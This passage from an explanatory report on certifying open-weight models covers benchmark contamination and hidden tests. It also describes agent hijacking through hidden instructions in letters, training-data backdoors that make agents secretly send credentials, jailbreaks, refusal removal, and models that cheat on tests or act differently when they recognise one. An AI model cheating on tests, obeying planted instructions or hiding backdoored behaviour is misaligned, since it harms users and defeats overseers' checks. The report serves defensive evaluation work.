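After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena revised its policy to promote fair and reproducible evaluation, in an update it dates to 27 May (LMArena, 2025). *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promises further improvements. There is some reason to check such promises, because LMArena had committed in December 2024 to showing models at consistent rates, and Singh and colleagues still saw disparities afterwards. They asked for more specific rules, such as publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Buyers can look for similar rules on any leaderboard.

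### GLM-5.2 on public and unpublished tests

GLM-5.2 looks much closer to the best closed models on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, than on PortBench, which is unpublished. It reached 93% of GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Verified but only 53% on PortBench. V4 Pro showed almost the same pattern.

Contamination is one possible explanation, because SWE-Bench Verified consists of real faults in well-known public software such as Django, and their repairs are also public. Another is that Z.ai tuned its model for this sort of task without training on the answers.

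But the two benchmarks test different skills, and CAISI allowed the models twice as much text on PortBench. Percentages also bunch together near the top of the scale, which makes gaps on an easier test look smaller. Opus 4.8's odds of solving a task are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both benchmarks, while GPT-5.5's are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench. So the evidence that GLM-5.2's public score is inflated depends heavily on which closed model it is compared with. A better check would test the models on software faults that programmers repaired after GLM-5.2's release, and see whether its score fell by more than those of other models trained before the repairs.

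The mathematics results are even less useful for ranking. All five models scored between 95% and 100% on all three school competitions that CAISI used. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview on SMT 2025, although Mythos Preview had more than twice GLM-5.2's score on building attacks. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated.

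The 5–10% drop in scores without Z.ai's prompt is at least as large as the spread between the five models, so leaving it out could by itself move GLM-5.2 from the middle of the group to last place. The prompt only specifies the answer's format, so some of the answers that lost marks may have been right but not recognised by the scoring program. A user who reads the answers might not notice a difference, but one who feeds them into other software might.

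### Secret and public test sets

Secret questions are the best protection against contamination and tuning. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't check secret tests for faulty questions, wrong answers or an unfair choice of tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses these risks in evaluations by private organisations that hide some or all of their methods.

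PortBench has the same weakness, though a government runs it. CAISI wrote the benchmark, is part of a government that competes with China, and found that two Chinese models did badly on it. There is no particular reason to suspect the result, but Z.ai can't examine the tasks and contest it. In its report on V4 Pro, CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, which would help, but a second laboratory would still need the tasks to repeat the test.

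Open weights make it easier to keep a test secret. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai never received the PortBench tasks. To test the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI had to send the tasks to outside cloud services. If those companies could keep and study the tasks, the test might be less secret the next time it is used.

A certifier could use public questions so that others can repeat the results, and secret ones to check for gaming. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret set before testing, and release the questions when it retires them. Anyone could then confirm that the certifier hadn't changed the questions after seeing the results. The secret set must be large enough to give precise scores. With standard errors of about five points, PortBench can reveal a large weakness in GLM-5.2 but can't show whether that model is better or worse than V4 Pro.

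### How item response theory merges benchmarks

A plain average of GLM-5.2's scores would combine 98% on school mathematics with 21% on building attacks, and would fall whenever CAISI added a harder test. Item response theory corrects for this by accounting for each task's difficulty, so solving 20% of hard tasks can indicate as much ability as solving 80% of easy ones.

The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If one model was tested only on an old benchmark and another only on a new one, a third model tested on both can link their results. For GLM-5.2's overall rating, CAISI combined results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks, six of them older. The method can also estimate a model's score from part of a benchmark, as it did for V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking puzzles.

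In its May report, CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. On CAISI's scale, that 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. Suppose V4 Pro has a 99% chance of solving one task, 50% for a second and 1% for a third. GPT-5.5's chances would be about 99.9%, 93% and 12%. The average rises only from 50% to 69%, because the easy task leaves almost no room for improvement and GPT-5.5 would still usually fail the hard one. A modest gap between two benchmark scores can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

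Ratings have error bars too. V4 Pro was rated 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, but the 95% intervals for their ratings were ± 28 and ± 46. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap just includes zero.

When two models take the same tasks, CAISI's version of the method ranks them by how many they solved, after weighting, regardless of which ones. The hospital should therefore look at the separate scores first and use the rating mainly to see roughly which generation of models Heron belongs to.

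### How far open models are behind closed ones

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from two months to eight, mostly because evaluators measure different things. In AISI's tests of cyber skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, the matching closed model was almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

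| Evaluator | Open model | Test | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as reported by CAISI | V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five areas | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall rating | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber rating | 4 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
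| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

The American estimate of an eight-month lag and the British estimate of four to seven months don't really conflict, because the first covers V4 Pro's overall ability and the second covers only cyber skills. When both institutes measured GLM-5.2's cyber skills, CAISI in its rating and AISI in its short tasks found it level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026. AISI gives less weight to the longer lag on network attacks because it has fewer of those tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

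The choice of tests can also create an apparent trend. The overall lag CAISI reported fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. But the V4 Pro evaluation included an abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, and the GLM-5.2 assessment had no such test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out a weak subject. Keeping the same tests for years doesn't solve this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake because every benchmark is a product of its era. As the leading models approach the maximum score on an old test, open models seem to catch up even if they are still behind on harder work.

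Some evaluators measure an open model's lag behind closed models at its release, and others on the day of writing. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. Averages over many releases vary less. Mozilla quotes an average lag of about four months from Epoch AI's general index.

Evaluators also choose different closed models for comparison. Raschka counts only models that the public could use. In its capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic place around their models, so it measured the models' maximum capability. For an attacker who can use only the public versions, the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models may be smaller than CAISI's cyber results suggest.

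These figures can't be used to predict when open models will reach the level of today's closed ones. Closed models improve in jumps, and AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber skills so far in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps, so its four-month lag doesn't show how long open models will need to make similar gains.

### Models that recognise a test

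A model may detect that a question comes from a test and behave differently. Its score will be too high if it tries harder on tests than in ordinary use, or too low if it deliberately does badly. There is little direct evidence that either has a large effect on ordinary accuracy. Developers train models to give right answers in both situations, so recognising a test affects accuracy less than it might affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers who report test recognition to state the conditions, the number of cases and the method of scoring.

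Cheating is a better-documented problem. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR in which models exploited the testing software or the visible test cases instead of doing the task. They present these cases as examples and don't estimate how common such behaviour is. In October 2026 Pogorelec reported that GLM-5.3 had cheated to reach correct answers in tests by the security laboratory Irregular. The scoring program counts such answers as right, so the score overstates how useful the model would be at the hospital, where the letters contain no hidden answers. Evaluators can reduce cheating by restricting internet access and keeping the answers off the test machine. They should also read a sample of the model's working and report the score with and without any tasks on which it cheated.

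To check whether a model detects when it is being tested, an evaluator can present the same tasks once as exam questions and once as ordinary work. If a model scored 82% on the exam version but 74% when the same cases appeared in letters from family doctors, a hospital using it should plan for 74%. The letters might be harder to read, so the evaluator should also give both versions to a few doctors and see whether their scores fall too.

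## Testing security for the organisation that runs the model

Suppose the hospital starts using Heron for more than summaries. It connects the model to its email, calendars and patient records, and the IT department uses it to write code. The hospital now faces new risks. A model file might run malicious code when loaded. A stranger might take control of Heron through a document it reads. Someone might have trained a backdoor into the weights. Heron might also write insecure code even if no one has tampered with it.

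A tester can show that a model file contains no malicious code, provided its format can store only data. For the other three dangers, the tester can only establish an upper limit on how often something goes wrong under stated conditions, or report that a search found nothing.

| Danger | Test | Best result a tester can give |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Check the format, and scan files that can contain code | Absence, if the format holds only data |
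| Agent hijacking | Plant attacks in the material the model reads | An upper limit for the attacks tried |
| Backdoor in the weights | Search for triggers, and monitor the model in use | Nothing found |
| Insecure generated code | Set programming tasks and examine the code | An upper limit for similar tasks and known kinds of flaw |

### Unsafe model files

A model's weights are numbers, but some of the file formats used to store them can also hold instructions. The best known is pickle, Python's standard format for saving data. A pickle file is in effect a small program for rebuilding the saved data, and it can call other functions on the computer that loads it. PyTorch, the most popular software for training models, saved weights this way for years. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can put malware into a model's files so that loading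 the model runs their code. No benchmark will reveal this, because benchmarks test the model's answers and the malware runs before the model gives any.

Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem. A safetensors file contains a list of names, sizes and positions, followed by the numbers, and the loading software never executes any of it. A tester can quickly check that a file follows the format, and a file that does can't run code unless the loading software has a bug. The tester should also check the rest of the download, since some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software will run if the user allows it.

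Scanners search pickle files for calls to dangerous functions, but they miss some. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. The files used unusual compression and were broken, so loading failed partway through, but only after the malicious instructions had run. A clean scan of a pickle file therefore means only that the scanner found nothing it recognises as dangerous. A certifier could refuse such files, or convert them to safetensors on an isolated machine and certify the converted version. Checking a file's signature does not replace these measures, because a signature identifies the publisher and not what the file does.

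### Agent hijacking

Heron might receive a letter that seems to come from a family doctor. At the bottom, in white type that no human reader would notice, is an instruction to forward the patient's records to an outside address. If Heron obeys, the sender gets the records without breaking into anything. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces this weakness to the way most agents combine the user's instructions and the material to be processed into a single input, without clearly separating what the model should obey from what it should only read.

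To test for hijacking, an evaluator gives the agent an ordinary task, plants an attack in the material it has to read, and counts how often the agent does what the attacker wants. The result depends heavily on which attacks the evaluator chooses. In work published in January 2025, CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the tasks in one workplace to develop attacks for this model, and tested them on the remaining tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces. A model that resists every known attack may still be easy to hijack with a new one.

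Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can repeat an attack. CAISI found that the average success rate across five attacker tasks was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. At Heron's rate of 5%, an attacker who sent 25 letters would have a 72% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. In practice they are not fully independent, because some attacks nearly always work and others nearly always fail. If they were, CAISI's success rate would have risen to almost 100% with 25 attempts. A certifier therefore has to measure repeated attempts directly.

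An evaluation should also report the results for each attacker task separately. In CAISI's test, the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The agent was much less likely to steal a large amount of data. An average would hide this difference and give a harmless email the same weight as a stolen database.

### CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek

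CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar events and documents. The benchmark had four attacker tasks, and attacks could reach the agent through any of the three kinds of material. For every combination of model, task and kind of material, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on a practice set, chose the most successful and measured it on new scenarios. Choosing the attack this way imitates an attacker who prepares, and measuring it on new scenarios avoids overstating the strength of an attack that happened to do well on the practice set.

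None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the final test. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 attempts. CAISI doesn't state the number of scenarios, so readers can't work out the limit for GLM-5.2. Even if they could, it would apply only to those attacks and to similar scenarios.

CAISI also used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model by testing one candidate after another. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The search covered only one attacker task and one route, with five runs, which is probably why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open models.

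This second test matters more for an open-weight model. Attackers can download GLM-5.2, practise on their own copy for weeks without anyone noticing, and then send the hospital a single email. The provider of a closed model might notice thousands of failed attempts. CAISI has the least evidence about this kind of attack, which GLM-5.2's users have most reason to fear.

The comparison with closed models also tests more than the weights. CAISI left the American developers' protective filters on and added none to GLM-5.2, since a company that runs the model itself gets none by default. This fairly compares what customers receive, but some of the gap may come from the filters, and the hospital could add its own.

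An earlier comparison was much worse for DeepSeek. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the finding applies to the files a company would download.

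NIST's announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and 12% against 1% would mean something quite different from 60% against 5%. It also quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a good reason for a laboratory in another country to repeat the measurement, though it doesn't make the measurement wrong. GLM-5.2's later result suggests that a Chinese open-weight model need not be extremely vulnerable.

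CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each one. Some models were much easier to hijack than others, but the more capable ones weren't consistently harder. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but not the other way round. A certifier with a small budget could therefore start with attacks that have worked on the most robust models.

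The hospital can get firmer assurance by restricting what Heron can do. If the software around Heron has no function for sending email, no letter can make Heron send an email, and a tester can confirm this by inspecting the software. A malicious letter could still make Heron write a false summary.

### How few documents it takes to plant a backdoor

Hijacking requires an attacker to reach a model in use, but a backdoor is already in the weights, and anyone who contributed to the training data could have put it there. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size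 with 250 of these documents, but not with 100.

For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely reduced the success of a backdoor that switched off a model's refusals.

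However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the number of documents needed probably depends on the behaviour. The experiment also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed at least 750 poisoned examples for a more elaborate backdoor. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models to behave normally until the computer's date reached 2026. After that, the models did the work the user requested but also sent the user's credentials to an outsider. They did this in at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned it. The larger model's average score on 18 benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the original's.

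A certifier who tested this model in 2025 would have found a capable, well-behaved agent. Repeating some tests with the clock set to later years, or with the hospital's name in the prompt, would take little effort, but doing so would reveal only the triggers that the tester thinks of.

### What the 2022 proof rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical search. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, for example by approving or rejecting loan applications.

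One construction adds a digital signature check to any classifier. An attacker with the private key can alter an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever answer the attacker wants. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. "Efficiently" means in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the guarantee doesn't cover a tester with unlimited computing power. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, which this construction does not hide.

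The other construction is hidden even from someone with all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker replaces those weights with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a version for a second kind of one-hidden-layer network, which relies on a different hardness assumption.

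Because of the signature construction, no practical set of test questions lets a certifier rule out backdoors in every classifier from an untrusted developer. Language models are vulnerable too. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites later work that built backdoors into transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. No efficient search can find the triggers for these backdoors, even with access to the weights.

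Despite the proof, some backdoors may still be detectable, and a certifier with a language model's weights may sometimes be able to tell that something is wrong. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the stronger construction covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended the result to language models, but with a form of cryptography that is still impractical. For a class of deep networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no detector could find, however much computing power it had.

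Retraining the model a little is not guaranteed to work either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but the usual training method no longer changes it. They suggest that a developer could prove it ran the agreed training procedure, using random numbers that someone else supplied. That would cost considerably more than ordinary training, and the developer would have to cooperate.

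All these constructions assume the attacker controls more than the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an attacker whose secret rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model can learn to recognise triggers from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the backdoor fails.

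Experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters supported this argument. For an easy secret rule, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. For a hard one, both were close to 50%, no better than guessing. But a certifier examining an unfamiliar model usually has no examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko could generate some with an existing search tool, which had been given the output to look for. The result is therefore more useful to a hospital that has found suspicious cases in its records than to a certifier testing a model before release.

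### Searching for backdoors

Despite these limits, a search can find backdoors whose makers did not use cryptography. Microsoft has developed a scanner for open-weight models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It first prompts the model to repeat text it has memorised, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. It then searches that text for fragments that attract unusual attention inside the model and make its output unusually predictable.

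According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These are good results, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be a serious nuisance for a site scanning thousands of models. The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because the output varies. It found a working trigger in most but not all of six such models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

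Microsoft's scanner benefits because part of a trigger is often, but not always, enough to activate a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that found phrases very similar to one model's trigger, none of which activated the backdoor. A certifier could treat such phrases as a reason to investigate further, but not as proof of a backdoor.

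Testers can also search for backdoors without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared fine-tuned models with their original and with a few clean fine-tuned versions. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But when Khilar played an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The method also needs a trusted original, so it might help with a derivative of Heron but not with Heron itself. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion parameters.

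The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years studying how to detect and remove backdoors in AI models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analysing weights works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Working backwards to find the input that triggers a backdoor was more successful but needed far more computing. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remained unsolved. The report describes large language models as a "security crisis" and recommends that organisations have an internal testing team or a certification body test models before critical use. A certification body would face the same technical limits, so its certificate should name the methods it used and the kinds of backdoor they can find. CAISI's mandate includes checking foreign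 models for backdoors, but its GLM-5.2 assessment reports no such search.

Monitoring what the model does may be more practical for the hospital. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. On 10,007 commands, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. At 2,000 legitimate commands a day, that would be about 35 false alarms. But all the malicious commands did the same thing, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks.

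Two other methods exposed this backdoor. The first needed only the weights, and involved sampling the model's output at high randomness until the malicious command appeared without its trigger. The second involved comparing the model with a clean one trained by the same recipe, which a site like Hugging Face could do but most hospitals could not. Alignment benchmarks did not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones.

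### Insecure generated code

A model with no backdoor can still write code that exposes its user to attack, because it learned from public code full of mistakes. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks chosen for their known security pitfalls, and 45% of the solutions contained a vulnerability. The rate for everyday work may be lower.

A certifier can run a similar test on Heron, using automated tools and human reviewers to check its code. If they find a flaw in 12 of 400 programs, the 95% interval for the true rate of flawed programs is roughly 1.7–5.2%. The hospital can use the top of that interval as an upper limit for similar tasks, but only for flaws that the tools or reviewers can recognise. It should still review Heron's code as it would a new programmer's.

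Politically sensitive wording in a request may also affect code quality. In November 2025 another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such wording, but in 27.2% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be an unintended effect of training than deliberate sabotage. The problem is separate from censorship of political answers, because a company could receive worse code without asking about politics.

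The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was among the largest effects in a test of many wordings. Suppose a model's true rate is always 19%, and a tester tries 50 wordings on 250 requests each. On average, the worst wording will seem five or six points worse than that by luck alone. A second laboratory could check the claim by trying the wordings that seemed to have an effect in CrowdStrike's test on new tasks, alongside neutral wordings of the same length. Since R1's weights are public, it could test the same model, and reviewers could judge the code without knowing which wording produced it.

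## Testing safeguards, before and after the weights are modified

Hijacking and backdoors threaten the organisation that runs Heron, while safeguards mostly protect other people by stopping the model from helping with harmful requests. Developers usually train the model to refuse, so that Heron declines if someone asks it to help shut down a water company's network. Testers usually send the model many such requests and count how often it helps.

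For an open-weight model, that count gives only a lower bound on misuse. People who hold the weights can use the model as it came, remove its refusals or train it further, and a determined attacker will choose whichever gives the most help. If *h*(*m*) is the harmful help someone can get from the model after modification *m*, then

max *h*(*m*) ≥ *h*(no modification),

and a refusal test measures only the right-hand side.

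A model's test results can differ greatly before and after its weights are modified. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss-120b. The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored higher than human experts.

A certifier can test the model in three states.

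| State of the model | What the tester does | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|
| As released | Sends harmful and harmless requests, with and without known tricks | Predicting how the model treats ordinary users and casual misusers |
| Refusals removed | Alters the model until it complies, then measures what it can do | Estimating what an attacker gets with little effort |
| Trained towards a dangerous skill | Adds specialised training and tools, then measures again | Estimating what a well-funded group could get |

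### GLM-5.2 as released

CAISI ran two tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards against cyber misuse and got opposite results. The first test used 30 single requests for content such as attack ideas, harmful code and ways around common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them.

CAISI then added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around refusals. It tried 30 public ones and used the most effective for each model. GLM-5.2 still complied with only a small share of the requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed. CAISI measured detail by checking each response for keywords relevant to the question. This measure is useful because a jailbroken model sometimes agrees to help and then produces nothing of value.

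The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench. The model, working as an agent for up to 300 messages, receives a browser component with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful exploit it can (code that uses the flaw to attack). GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request isn't overtly malicious.

GLM-5.2 therefore seems to react more to the stated purpose than to the work, and a criminal can leave the purpose out. But security researchers also build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so a model that refused all such tasks would be less useful to them.

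Both tests were small. If a model refuses none of ten tasks, its true refusal rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 26%. If a model complies with three of 30 requests, its true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

### Why SaferAI found no refusals

The French non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was set in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (work that can serve both good and harmful ends), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests.

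SaferAI and CAISI probably agree on cyber. SaferAI's cyber benchmark seems to test capability, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish running the benchmark on it. A capability benchmark is more like CAISI's exploit tasks than its 30 openly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the exploit tasks either.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. The choice of questions may be one reason for the discrepancy, because a model has less reason to refuse a dual-use laboratory problem than a question whose answer is mainly useful for harm.

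Results may also depend on how responses are scored. CAISI reported the share of responses that an AI grader judged "fully compliant". Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions fully and 30 vaguely. An evaluator who counts explicit refusals would report 0%, while one who counts full compliance would report 70%. A reader may wrongly infer from the second figure that the model refused 30% of the time. Neither measure shows whether the answers were correct, and CAISI notes that its biology benchmark doesn't assess accuracy.

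How the model was run could also have contributed. CAISI ran the weights itself with Z.ai's recommended system prompt and no added filters. The Next Web doesn't report where or how SaferAI ran the model. A certifier who publishes a refusal rate should therefore publish the kind of request, the stated purpose, the scoring rule and any filters with it.

### Refusing too much

Opus 4.7's refusals also have a drawback. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse data from a break-in by a rogue agent built with OpenAI's technology. The episode raised fears that American companies' restrictions on cybersecurity work would drive customers to Chinese models.

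Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Even if he is right about the balance between attackers and defenders, rating models on refusal rate alone would give the best score to one that refused every request, including those from defenders.

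A better test pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar. The American company Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small this way, using text, images and audio in 17 languages, according to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. If Heron refuses both requests in a pair, it is probably reacting to the topic. A certifier could report how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, as China's national standard already requires for public services.

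### GLM-5.3's safeguards

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work seems to have achieved little. In simulated tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

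Another laboratory should repeat the test, since Anthropic competes with Z.ai. As in CAISI's hijacking tests, the comparison is partly between a model running on its own and a service with added safeguards. The difference is still real for attackers, because they can run GLM-5.3 without any outside filter.

### Removing the refusals

CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It calls its results a lower bound because of abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal signal associated with refusing. An attacker may not need to apply the technique, since thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced open-weight models are already on Hugging Face, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

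*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of modified models so far. It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with nine methods of tampering. Six methods fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless data, as an honest user might, and one alters the model's internal states while it runs.

An attack can fail just because the attacker chose poor settings, such as training too fast or too briefly. So for each pair of model and attack, a program searched for good settings over 40 trials, for a total of 7,560. A certifier who tried each attack only once could easily mistake a weak safeguard for a strong one.

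Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an existing scoring method in which an AI model grades each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores close to 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. An average of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that the model complied with 74% of the requests. A high score shows that the model is willing to help and sounds competent, but its answers may still be wrong.

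The search also limited how much ability the model could lose. Heavy tampering can damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but retains little knowledge, and few attackers would want such a model. Without the limit, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B led to one whose score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only versions that had lost at most 10% of their original MMLU-Pro score. The 10% is relative, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. They used 560 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about two percentage points, so a version that had really lost slightly more than 10% could sometimes pass by luck. A general test also can't show whether the model kept the particular knowledge an attacker wants.

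Within this limit, every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. For the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering, so its safeguards were already weak.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, and they didn't do much better. The most resistant, built with a method called TAR, had a worst score 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% even before tampering, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A certifier should therefore measure how much ability a defence removes as well as how much harm it prevents.

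Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, one carefully tuned defence lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. So the claim that a model "resists tampering" means little unless the certifier states how strong the attacks were.

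Developers' own figures for resistance tend to be optimistic. In a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

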